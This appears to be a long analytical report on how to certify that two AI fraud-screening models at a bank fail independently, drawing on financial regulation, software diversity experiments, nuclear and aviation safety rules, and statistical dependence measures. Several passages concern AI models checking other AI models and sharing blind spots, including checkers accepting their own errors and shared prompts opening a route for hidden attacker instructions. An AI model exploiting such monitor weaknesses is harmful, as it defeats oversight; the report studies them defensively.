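In November 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) published *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026). According to EconoTimes' summary of the paper, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), banks and asset managers increasingly use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management, and the same technology can expose them to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks. Those risks could include shared errors as well as outages.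 The paper proposes better data on who uses AI, stronger oversight of critical providers, and changes to market safeguards and supervisors' abilities. Better data on AI use would help a supervisor see that thirty banks rent the same model, but it would not show how often that model and the one it is usually paired with are wrong together.

The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), which contains the paper, says more plainly that heavy reliance on a small cluster of outside providers, along with cyber threats, adds to operational risk. The ECB also supervises the largest euro-area banks directly, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that banks' use of AI is one of the ECB's supervisory priorities for 2026 to 2028. Supervisors can therefore ask the bank about A and B under that priority, but the priority does not specify what the bank's answer must be.

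The clearest official statement about shared errors comes from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the whole financial system. The committee's report, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), ranks the features of AI that could make a crisis worse. The concentration of providers comes second. "Model uniformity" comes third: if many firms use similar models, they can end up with the same exposures and amplify market movements by reacting alike.

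This is an error shared between firms, whereas the bank's problem is an error shared between two models inside one firm. Solving one doesn't solve the other. Suppose ten banks all screen payments with the same A and B, which fail independently. Each bank misses only 0.06% of frauds, but a criminal who finds a payment that gets past both models at one bank can probably use it at the other nine. A certificate for the pair could therefore be correct at every bank and still give a supervisor little assurance about the system as a whole.

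Cecchetti and colleagues propose changes to capital and liquidity requirements, stronger circuit breakers (rules that halt trading when prices move too fast), labels on financial products that use AI, and better-equipped supervisors. Several of these would reduce the damage after models fail together. Their main proposals do not include a test of which models fail together. They also point out that the main AI developers are outside the reach of financial supervisors, so a supervisor who wanted such a test might have trouble getting the developers' records on their models.

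The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the financial regulators of the major economies, drew a similar distinction in its November 2024 report, which the BIS's *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025) discusses. The FSB treated dependence on a few service providers as a separate vulnerability from market correlation, the tendency of firms with similar models and data to act alike. In 2026 it consulted on sound practices for financial firms that use AI. Even once final, these practices would bind a bank only if its own regulator adopted them.

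### Outside finance

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers of devices that contain software to reduce the risk from a single fault. It doesn't require a second model, and it doesn't require a hospital that reads scans with two models to find out how often both miss the same tumour.

Most energy companies must also follow the EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, as must hospitals and many public bodies. NIS2 requires them to have backups and disaster recovery, and to consider the security of their suppliers. An AI system that serves as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water is also high-risk under the AI Act, so it falls under Article 15, which makes redundancy optional. Neither law requires two AI models from different companies. Nuclear regulators have long worried about a similar problem, that one fault could disable all the digital systems that shut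 down a reactor, but they did not write their rules with today's AI models in mind.

There seems to be no diversity rule for military AI either, and the main recent event in US defence left contractors who want a second model with one fewer supplier to choose from. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government responded by putting the company on a supply-chain blacklist, which as of June was due to take effect later in the year (Dey, Dastin and Thomas, 2026, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*).

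Civilian government buyers care mostly about price and lock-in. The White House budget office's 2025 memorandum on buying AI directs US agencies to guard against dependence on one vendor, for instance by making sure they can move their data and models elsewhere. This rule addresses market power, so an agency can comply while using a single model. The memorandum doesn't call for an agency with two models to compare the models' mistakes.

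### The shutdown of June 2026

The best argument for having a second provider is that a government order can cut off access to a provider's models. On 12 June 2026 the US government sent Anthropic an export-control directive about two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), which carries Anthropic's own post, reports that the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The government cited national security but, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the concern.

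Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone to be sure of complying with the US directive. The directive did not order a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). The company chose not to try the alternative of sorting customers by nationality on a shared cloud service, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, also reported the shutdown.

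Anthropic's decision to cut off American customers too made little difference to a bank in Frankfurt. The US government considers nearly all of the bank's staff foreign nationals, so the bank would have lost access to both models even if the ban had applied only to foreign nationals. The harm was probably limited, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier and few banks approve a new model for critical work that fast. But if the same order had covered a model that had been screening payments for a year, the bank would have lost it without notice.

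A second provider protects against this kind of loss. If A had been one of the two models, the bank could have continued using B alone, though it would have missed more frauds until it replaced A.

Even for this purpose, using models from two different companies isn't always enough. The Next Web describes the directive as, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at specific AI models. If the government issues another that covers the most capable models of every American company, a bank that rents model A from one and model B from another will lose both. A European or Chinese model, or one whose weights the bank has already downloaded and runs on its own machines, would be a safer backup. The directive covered two named models rather than everything Anthropic sells, so an older Anthropic model might have been enough to keep the service running.

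### Alternatives that nobody has to test

The advice that banks now hear fits the shutdown well. Raconteur's *Banking on AI resilience* tells them to audit their technology suppliers, reduce lock-in, keep viable alternatives and rehearse what happens when a key model goes dark. The official texts point the same way, and those that say the most about shared errors are the ones that nobody has to obey:

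| Text | Force | Outages | Market concentration | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Binding; multi-vendor strategy optional | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems; redundancy optional | Yes | No | Errors of one system only |
| NIS2 | Binding | Yes | No | No |
| UK Critical Third Parties regime | Binding on nine suppliers | Yes | Yes | No |
| ECB paper, November 2026 | Advice | Yes | Yes | In general terms |
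| Cecchetti and colleagues | Advice | Yes | Yes | Yes, between firms |
| FSB report, November 2024 | Advice | Yes | Yes | Yes, between firms |

This pattern is understandable. A regulator can see an outage as it happens and can count suppliers from a register of contracts, but to learn that two models miss the same frauds, someone has to find the frauds that neither model reported. Regulators also wrote most of these rules with cloud computing in mind, where the customer wants the replacement to behave exactly like the original. Whether they should now require a certificate of failure independence is a separate question, and such a requirement would have its own costs.

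In the meantime, a plan that satisfies the continuity rules can make the bank's screening worse. Suppose A becomes unavailable and the bank follows its exit strategy by replacing it with C, which misses 10% of frauds. Nobody has compared C with B. If their failure correlation is 0.3, as it was for A and B, both miss the same 1.8% of frauds, more than twice the old rate. If C misses every fraud that B misses, that rises to 3%, and C adds no protection. The bank's continuity report would look equally good in both cases, because payments never stopped and models from two companies still checked each one.

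## How have other industries judged claims of independence?

Certifiers of reactors, aircraft and cars mostly judge whether two systems are independent by looking at how engineers built them. They rarely count how often both fail, because such systems fail too seldom. But researchers showed forty years ago that building two systems separately doesn't make their failures independent.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

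In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software reliable the way they made hardware reliable, by running several versions at once and taking a vote. Voting works as well as they hoped only if separately written versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, using 27 missile-launch programs. Students at two American universities wrote the programs under instructions not to discuss the work with each other.

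Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common entry test might have filtered out the shared mistakes they were looking for. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

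Taking one program from each university would not have guaranteed independent failures. One program from Virginia failed 323 times and one from California failed 936 times. If they had failed independently, they would probably have shared no failures (the expected number is 0.3), but the California program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed. In another pair, also with one program from each university, the programs failed 2,297 and 264 times and shared one failure, about what independence predicts. An auditor who knew only where the programs came from could not have told these pairs apart.

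The auditor couldn't have done it just by looking for shared mistakes in the code, either. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because of rounding. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. Three points can lie on a line in two ways, and two programs overlooked the same one. One failed 231 times as a result, and the other failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too.

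The experiment has limits. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, the longest program had about a thousand lines, and Knight and Leveson confined their conclusion to this one problem. They also didn't conclude that extra versions are useless. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three of these programs, combined by voting, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups did worse than some single programs.

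### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Separately written programs fail together for the same reason that A and B both miss well-disguised frauds: some inputs are hard for everyone. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine everyone who might write the program, and define θ(x) as the share of them whose program would fail on input x. Now pick two of these programs at random. On any particular input they fail independently, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that come up in use gives

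joint failure rate = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate that independence predicts. The second is zero if all the inputs that come up in use are equally hard, and positive otherwise. So if difficulty varies, two separately written programs can be expected to fail together more often than independence predicts.

Even a tiny variance can account for most joint failures. Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which every program succeeds on 99% of the inputs, while θ ranges from 0.1 to 0.7 on the rest. A program picked at random fails on 0.58% of inputs, and two fail together on 0.37%, which is 110 times the rate under independence. When the first program fails, the second fails 64% of the time, because the first failure is a sign that the input is hard.

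Shared failures caused by hard inputs are difficult to distinguish from those caused by unclear instructions. Knight and Leveson thought none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in their specification. Ron and colleagues gave the same specification to AI coding agents and traced most of the errors to weaknesses in it. This matters for the bank because it presumably gives A and B the same definition of fraud.

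θ also depends on how people write the programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to two programs made by different methods, each with its own θ:

joint failure rate = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Two methods can therefore fail together less often than independent methods would, if the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other. Suppose half of the bank's frauds involve stolen cards and half involve hijacked accounts. Model A misses 4% of the card frauds and none of the others, and model B misses 6% of the hijacked accounts and none of the others. Their overall miss rates are still 2% and 3%, but they never miss the same fraud.

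Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application, though. Calculations from the 27 programs gave a positive correlation, and the experiment that gave a negative one used planted errors and was, in their view, contrived. They still expect two different methods to beat one method used twice if the methods are equally reliable. If the second method is much worse, the bank may be better off with two programs made with the first.

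### Nuclear power: how much diversity is enough?

Nuclear regulators had to write rules on independence when computers began to replace the analog circuits that shut down reactors. According to the National Academies, the staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted a position in 1992 that required applicants to assess the diversity of their digital control systems.

Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* sorts the differences between two safety systems into six kinds: design, equipment, function, people, software and signals (the physical quantities each system measures). Applicants found the method hard to use because there was no guidance on which combinations of differences were enough. They typically concluded that using different people was least likely to leave them unsure of the regulator's decision.

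The NRC's *Diversity Strategies for Nuclear Power Plant Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2010) supplies the missing answer with three standard combinations. The first pairs fundamentally different technologies, such as a computer and analog circuits, as at the Sizewell plant in Britain. The second pairs two kinds of digital technology, such as an ordinary processor and a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers configure for a particular task. The third pairs two makes of ordinary processor and makes up for their similarity by adding differences elsewhere. The basic version of this third combination lists twelve deliberate differences, including different algorithms, programming languages, operating systems and signals. Only two of the twelve involve using different companies.

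Reviewers compare a proposed design with these lists. They also check whether a difference on paper is real, since a gate array that imitates an ordinary processor may lose the benefit of being a different technology. For a design that fits none of the lists, they can use a scoring tool that ranks it against the standard combinations and common practice in nuclear and other industries.

If the design passes, it counts as adequately protected against the common-cause failures identified in an earlier analysis of the plant. Passing is useful, but it doesn't establish a joint failure rate. The NRC lists are based on expert judgement and on what other plants and industries do, so a good score mainly shows that a design has the kinds of difference that experienced engineers already use. Under the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), reviewers still examine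 how a digital system handles common-cause failures from hidden design defects.

### Aircraft, cars and independent verifiers

In aviation, a developer can build part of a system less rigorously if the system's parts are independent. ARP4754, the industry's guidelines for developing aircraft systems, grades the rigour of development from A, the strictest, to E. A function whose failure would be catastrophic normally needs level A. But if that failure could happen only when two independent parts both go wrong, the developer can build one to level A and the other to a level as low as C, or both to level B.

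ARP4754 distinguishes two forms of independence. Functional independence means the two parts do different things, so that a mistake in one set of requirements doesn't affect both. Development independence means the parts are different items developed separately, so that one design or coding error is unlikely to end up in both. Assessors examine the requirements and the development process, and don't measure how often both parts fail.

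Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed about whether to use separately developed software. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Airbus used it in the A320, A330 and A340 families, but the certification of those aircraft did not rely on it. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted contact between software engineers and system engineers, which is an important way to catch mistakes in the requirements. The guidelines at the time let a company substitute such software for some standard checks if it demonstrated the benefit.

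The car industry gives a similar kind of credit for independence. ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. A developer can split a level D requirement between two elements and develop each to level B, but only if the elements are sufficiently independent. Engineers show this with a dependent failure analysis. They list what the elements share, such as a power supply, sensor, software library or development tool. Then they look for ways one fault could disable both elements or spread from one to the other, and show how the design prevents it. The analysis doesn't produce a joint failure rate, yet accepting two level B elements in place of one level D element is much like multiplying failure rates, as the bank did to get its 0.06%.

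IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software, covers the checker's independence from the developer. Ghanem lists three forms of this independence: technical, managerial and financial. Roughly, the checker uses people who did not develop the software, decides for itself what to examine, and controls its own budget. An organisation that meets all three conditions can describe its work as independent verification and validation. These conditions protect the checker from pressure, but they do not address how often checker and developer make the same mistake. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all three while using the same AI model, and therefore share its blind spots.

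### The beta factor

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant, comes closer to providing a joint failure rate. Engineers applying it estimate a beta factor (β), the share of a channel's failures that have a common cause and so disable the other channel too. Suppose two identical channels each fail 1% of the time and β is 0.05. Common causes then disable both channels 0.05% of the time, and separate faults coincide another 0.009% of the time, for a total of 0.059%. That is about six times the 0.01% expected if the channels failed independently. Adding a third or fourth channel can't bring the total below 0.05%.

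Engineers usually estimate β with a checklist. They give points for measures such as physical separation, different technologies and separate maintenance, and a higher total gives a lower β. This estimate, too, is based on the design rather than on observed failures of the pair. The measures receive direct credit because β is used to calculate whether the system meets its reliability target.

Ghanem and Al-Bander transfer the method to an AI system and the AI model that audits it. Every component that the two share, such as a base model, training data or software tools, has some chance of making both miss a fault. Let γ be the chance that at least one shared component does so. If none does, each model misses the fault independently with probability q. Then

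miss rate of each model: p = γ + (1 − γ)q

joint failure rate = γ + (1 − γ)q²

β = γ / p

They estimate β from Kohli's panel of nine AI judges, which has roughly two effective votes. That implies a failure correlation of about 0.44. Assuming each judge misses 10% of faults, γ is 4.6% and β is 0.46, so nearly half of a judge's misses would have a common cause. Ghanem and Al-Bander say that IEC 61508 leads engineers to expect a β between 0.005 and 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics.

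The assumed miss rate makes little difference, since β would be 0.44 if the judges missed 2% of faults and 0.53 if they missed 30%. β equals ρ / (1 − q), so when failures are rare, β and the failure correlation are almost equal. The AI beta factor is therefore Kohli's correlation rescaled, with an added explanation (shared components) that his data don't establish. The comparison with electronics is also rough, because the IEC 61508 checklist is for hardware faults, while the judges made errors of judgement on a different task from auditing. Ghanem and Al-Bander themselves call the transfer indicative only.

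They also raise a more serious problem. In their model, two auditors with no shared components are independent, but by Eckhardt and Lee's argument such auditors would still both miss the hard cases. Removing shared components doesn't remove shared difficulty, so 0.46 is an upper limit on the share of misses that it could prevent from being common. To show how much this matters, Ghanem and Al-Bander compare their model with one that has no shared components, only faults of varying difficulty. They set both models to give the same miss rates for one reviewer and for two:

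| Number of reviewers | All miss, if independent | All miss, if they share components | All miss, if faults vary in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | One in a billion | 4.64% | 0.94% |

Nobody can tell the last two columns apart by testing a pair. This doesn't matter for a certificate that only states the pair's joint failure rate, because the rate is the same whatever the cause. But the bank needs to know the cause to lower the rate. If the cause is shared components, adding more models with the same components will hardly help, and the bank needs one built differently. If the cause is difficulty, a third model could catch about a third of what the first two miss.

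### Mortgage ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies also had to put a number on dependence, and they got it wrong when many people were relying on it. Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of home loans and sold claims on each pool in layers. The lower layers absorbed the first losses, so the top layer lost money only if a great many borrowers defaulted. Its rating therefore depended heavily on how correlated the agency assumed defaults to be. A triple-A rating was very valuable because it let cautious investors, such as pension funds, buy the security and let banks hold little capital against it.

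Suppose two loans each have a 10% chance of default, and a security loses money only if both default. The chance of a loss is 1% if defaults are independent, 3.7% if their correlation is 0.3, and 10% if the loans always default together. Banks also pooled the riskier layers of many securities and divided those pools into layers again, so they relied on the correlation assumption twice. If a new security combines two of these two-loan securities and loses money only when both do, the chance of a loss is 0.01% if all four loans default independently and 10% if they always default together.

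The loans did share a common cause of default in house prices. The agencies drew largely on data from years without a large nationwide fall in American house prices, so defaults had looked local. When prices fell across the country, borrowers defaulted together. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 later lost that rating. Besides misjudging the correlation, the agencies underestimated how many individual borrowers would default. The banks that sold the securities also paid for the ratings.

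The bank's fraud tests could go wrong in the same way. If the bank measures A and B during a quiet year and criminals then discover a trick that gets past both, the joint failure rate will jump even though neither model has changed.

### What carries over to models with undisclosed training

Counting joint failures is the method that carries over best to AI models, although the safety industries rarely use it. Regulators require catastrophic failures of an aircraft system to be so rare that nobody expects one in the life of the fleet, which engineers usually take to mean one in a billion per hour. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify an assumption of independence at rates that low. The bank's models miss 2% and 3% of frauds, which is often enough for an auditor to run them on known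 frauds and count how many both miss, without knowing how either company trained its model.

Scoring the design works poorly for AI models, because the scorer has to know the design. An auditor of A and B usually can't find out what data the two models trained on, or whether one learned from the other's answers. Even with full disclosure, a checklist would need a weight for each shared component. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that nobody can estimate those weights today, so a β from an AI checklist would be a guess.

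A dependent failure analysis is still useful for the parts the bank controls, such as the prompts, customer data, fraud labels and hosting. It can give the auditor a good reason to refuse a certificate, for example if both models read a customer record that the bank's software has cut short. But it cannot show that the models fail independently, because they may share a weakness from training that neither company discloses.

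The bank can also copy the nuclear engineers and deliberately make the two checks different. It could show A the details of the payment and B the customer's recent behaviour, so that a disguise that works on one is less likely to work on the other. Or it could replace B with hand-written rules, which have no training to disclose. Ghanem and Al-Bander favour such a fixed check for the findings that matter most, but warn that it catches only the problems its writers thought of and can share a faulty data feed or a mistaken specification with the model.

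None of these differences should earn credit until someone has measured their effect on joint failures. The old aviation guidelines made the company making the claim responsible for that, and the bank has the same responsibility. Until then, the bank can do what Airbus did and run the second system without relying on it to meet the safety requirement.

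## What exactly should the certificate claim?

The certificate should state that the joint failure rate is below a limit, for one failure class and one configuration of the two models. That rate is the share of frauds that will get past both A and B, and the bank can set the limit based on how much loss it will accept.

An auditor could instead report finding no significant dependence between the failures, or certify that the failure correlation or the coincident-failure ratio is below a limit. These claims sound closer to independence than a joint failure rate does, but each can be true of a pair that lets a lot of fraud through. (The auditor can't certify failure independence itself, because no finite test can show that a correlation is exactly zero.)

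### "No significant dependence"

Suppose the true failure correlation between A and B is 0.1, and both models miss the same 0.30% of frauds, five times the rate expected under independence. The auditor knows their separate miss rates and tests them on 200 known frauds. If the models failed independently, the auditor would expect 0.12 joint misses, and would need to see at least two to reject independence at the usual 5% level. This pair produces fewer than two about 88% of the time, in which case the auditor reports no significant dependence. With 5,000 frauds, the auditor would need at least seven joint misses, and the same pair would pass less than 1% of the time.

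A bank that wants a clean report therefore has an incentive to order a small test, and a huge test may fail the bank over a dependence that hardly matters. At a correlation of 0.005, for example, the joint failure rate is 0.072% instead of 0.06%, but a test on a million frauds would almost certainly find the dependence statistically significant.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), reviewers looked for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text that a Claude model had generated. GPT-5.4's score did not differ significantly from that of the original model reviewing in a fresh session, but Song notes that this doesn't establish that the two are equivalent. An auditor who wants to certify that dependence is small has to assume it is large until the data rule that out, which requires setting a limit on some measure of dependence.

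### Limits on correlation and on the ratio

A low correlation or ratio is compatible with frequent joint failures if the models are bad enough. Compare the bank's pair with two weaker models, D and E:

| Pair | Separate miss rates | Failure correlation | Coincident-failure ratio | Joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2% and 3% | 0.30 | 13 | 0.78% |
| D and E | 20% and 20% | 0.05 | 1.2 | 4.8% |

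D and E are close to independent by either measure, and they let through six times as many frauds.

The ratio is also flawed because it can't exceed 1 divided by the higher of the two miss rates. If the certificate requires a ratio of at most 5, every pair in which one model misses 20% of frauds will pass, including two copies of the same model. A bank could meet the requirement by replacing B with a model that misses more frauds.

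The same problem occurs with real data. Gorbett and colleagues also compared their probes with the models' own yes-or-no answers, which they adjusted so that both methods accepted claims equally often. Switching from the answers to logistic probes cut the joint failure rate from 14.5% to 8.8% of false claims, because the probes were more accurate. Yet the failure correlation rose by 0.12, and the coincident-failure ratio rose from about 1.4 to 1.9. A limit on either measure would have favoured the models' own answers, even though they produced more joint failures.

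Ghanem's version of the ratio, for a model that writes code and another that reviews it, can mislead in the same way. Suppose the writer puts flaws in 10% of its programs, and the reviewer misses 20% of the flaws that someone else planted but 50% of the writer's. Then 5% of all programs are flawed and pass review, compared with 2% if the two models failed independently, so the ratio is 2.5. A reviewer that misses 60% of all flaws, whoever made them, has a perfect ratio of 1 but lets more flawed programs through, 6% of the total.

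The ratio also rises if the planted flaws are easier to spot than the writer's own. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, adjusts for this. It hides from each checking model who produced an answer, and looks only at answers already known to be wrong. It then estimates how much more likely the checker is to accept its own errors, after allowing for how lenient that checker is and how readily checkers in general accept each model's errors. An auditor could use the same adjustment when the writer and reviewer are different models.

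### A limit on the joint failure rate

Limiting the joint failure rate avoids these problems because it limits the harm directly, but it doesn't show whether the second model contributes anything. If A missed only 0.1% of frauds, the bank could pair A with a copy of A and still meet a limit of 0.2%. So the certificate should also give each model's own failure rate. The reader can then calculate what Gorbett and colleagues call coverage, the share of the better model's errors that the other model exposes. In their experiments, coverage averaged 39% with logistic probes and 43% with the other type of probe.

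The joint failure rate also works for more than two models, where pairwise correlations aren't enough. For example, three models might face four equally common types of case. In one arrangement, all three fail on the first type, and each fails alone on a different one of the others. In another, each pair fails together on a different type, and no model fails on the fourth. Every model fails half the time in both arrangements, and every pairwise correlation is zero. But all three fail together on a quarter of cases in the first arrangement and never in the second.

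Real models have shown a similar gap. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* reports that all 67 models in its largest pool failed together on 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to all their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. If the bank adds a third model, it still needs to measure how often all three fail together, because it can't work that out from three certificates for pairs.

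### Independent once you know the difficulty

Hard cases can make models fail together, as the example of well-disguised frauds showed. In a simpler example, two models each fail independently on 20% of the hardest tenth of cases and never fail on the rest. Each model then fails on 2% of all cases, and both fail on 0.4%, ten times the 0.04% expected if their failures were independent across all cases.

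These models are conditionally independent, meaning that once you know how hard a case is, learning that one model failed on it doesn't help you predict whether the other failed too. But the bank assumes they are unconditionally independent when it multiplies their miss rates, and they are not. An auditor could truthfully certify conditional independence while the bank missed ten times as many frauds as it expected.

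The same example shows that the ratio and the correlation can improve as things get worse. If hard cases become twice as common, the joint failure rate doubles to 0.8%, but the ratio falls from 10 to 5 and the correlation from 0.18 to 0.17. (All of these figures depend on the mix of cases in the test, which the auditor has to choose separately.)

Conditional independence is still worth testing if the aim is to find out whether two models are secretly related, for instance because one learned from the other's answers. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built two measures for this purpose in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*.

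Their Behavioral Entanglement Index (BEI) looks for joint failures that difficulty doesn't explain. For a given pair, the difficulty d of a question is the share of the other models that got it wrong. A fitted curve for each model gives p(d), its chance of failing a question of that difficulty. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the two models fail independently on questions of equal difficulty. The index is then

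BEI = average over all questions of (1 − d) × (F − p1(d)·p2(d))

where F is 1 if both models failed and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − d gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. Take a question that 10% of the other models failed, and suppose the pair's own chances of failing it were 5% and 8%. A joint failure adds 0.896 to the total. On a question that 90% failed, where the pair's chances were 85% and 90%, it adds 0.024.

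Kuai and colleagues test whether a pair's index is higher than chance would produce. They use the fitted probabilities to simulate the two models failing independently, then compare the real index with the simulated ones. They also correct for testing many pairs.

Their other measure, Cumulative Information Gain (CIG), is based on whether two models that both fail choose the same wrong answer. Raw agreement is weak evidence that two models are related, because some wrong answers are attractive to models in general. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions, found that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, often because it was an attractive one. CIG therefore uses the other models' mistakes to estimate how popular each wrong option is. If 80% of those mistakes were one option, two unrelated models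 that both failed would both pick it 64% of the time, so their agreement would count for little. The null hypothesis is that each failing model chooses its wrong answer independently, with probabilities equal to these popularities.

Kuai and colleagues applied both measures to 18 models from six families, using 1,000 biology and psychology questions. Two generations of Llama had the highest BEI, at 0.053, but the next highest was between Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5, which come from different companies. The two Llama models also had by far the highest CIG, at 0.133. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were next at 0.0525, just ahead of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, at 0.0523. GPT-5 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet had a CIG of 0.047. All of these results were statistically significant, but the measures don't show whether the cause is distillation, similar training data or something else.

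Three of the models also judged answers to other questions. Their approvals tended to be less reliable when they had a high BEI or CIG with the model being judged (rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.52), while the ordinary failure correlation barely predicted reliability (0.06). This supports the two measures, but the association may partly reflect the weakness of the models being judged, since approved answers from a weak model are more often wrong whoever the judge is. The BEI correlation also depends on weighting by the factor 1 − d. Without it, the correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.29, and from 0.44 to 0.03 on a separate set of mathematics problems.

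Knowing which models were related didn't help much in combining their verdicts. When three judges voted, weighting each by its accuracy raised the verdicts' accuracy from 84.7% to 88.1%, and also accounting for BEI and CIG raised it to 88.2%.

BEI shows the bank whether A and B are more alike than their difficulty with the cases explains, but not how often both fail. The two models that failed only on the hardest tenth would have an expected BEI of zero, despite failing together ten times as often as independence predicts. BEI can also miss a mistake that every model makes. If all of them learned the same misconception from the web, the question counts as maximally hard and gets zero weight, so the joint failure doesn't affect the index. CIG can't measure similarity in missed frauds at all, because there is only one way to miss a fraud and the formula gives zero for every pair.

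### Working back from tolerated harm

Suppose the bank meets 100,000 frauds a year, worth €500 each on average, and will accept losses of €100,000 from frauds that both models miss (invented figures again). That is 200 frauds, so the joint failure rate must not exceed 0.2%. Rearranging the joint-failure formula gives the highest correlation that A and B can have:

highest tolerable ρ = (limit − p1·p2) / √(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2)) = (0.002 − 0.0006) / 0.0239 ≈ 0.06

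In terms of the other measures, the ratio can be at most 3.3, and B has to catch 90% of the frauds that A misses. The bank would lose about €30,000 a year if the models failed independently, and about €390,000 a year at a correlation of 0.3.

A correlation of 0.06 is very low. The least correlated pair in Kohli's panel of nine judges had a correlation of 0.16, which at the bank's miss rates would give a joint failure rate of 0.44%, more than twice the limit. Those judges were doing a different task, so the bank's pair could be less correlated, but a pair that met the limit would be unusual.

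Some reports of diversity look less encouraging after the same conversion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had models check other models' work against lists of requirements. It describes the overlap between the errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as surprisingly low, at 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding. If overlap means the number of cases both models got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong, the same overlap between A and B would give a joint failure rate of 0.7% to 0.85%. Meeting the bank's limit would require an overlap of about 4%.

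The acceptable correlation changes whenever either model changes. If B improved and missed only 1% of frauds, a correlation of 0.13 would be acceptable. If both models missed 5%, they would exceed the limit even with a correlation of zero. This is another reason to certify the joint failure rate, because its limit depends on the losses the bank will accept and doesn't have to change with the models.

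### One claim for each failure class

The joint failure rate across all frauds can meet the limit while the bank loses far more than the limit was meant to allow. Suppose 90% of the bank's frauds involve stolen cards and average €200, and 10% involve hijacked accounts and average €3,200. Both models miss the same fraud in 0.1% of the card cases and 1.1% of the hijacked-account cases. The overall joint failure rate is exactly 0.2%, but the bank loses about €370,000 a year instead of €100,000, nearly all of it from hijacked accounts. The bank needs a separate limit for each class of fraud, and another for false alarms if it wants assurance about those.

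Ghanem asks for the ratio to be reported separately for each type of flaw, because a reviewer may be independent of a writer on memory errors but make the same mistakes as the writer about who is allowed to do what. The certificate should also report the ratio separately for each task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found high correlations between leading models' forecasting errors, whereas the correlation between human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3. These correlations aren't comparable with the overlap between requirement checkers, but nobody should use a certificate for checking work as evidence about forecasting.

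If the auditor hasn't tested a type of fraud, the certificate should say so, and the bank should assume that B catches none of the cases of that type that A misses. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a design for having several AI models approve an action, defines failure correlation separately for each domain. When models come from one family and there is no better evidence, it treats their correlation as high, up to 1.

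### The configuration is part of the claim

A model's failures depend on its prompts, tools and information sources, so the certificate has to name these for each model. Ghanem warns that sharing them can give both models the same configuration flaw or the same opening for an attacker's hidden instructions. If A and B look up customers in the same out-of-date database, they may both approve a payment to an account that the bank has already flagged.

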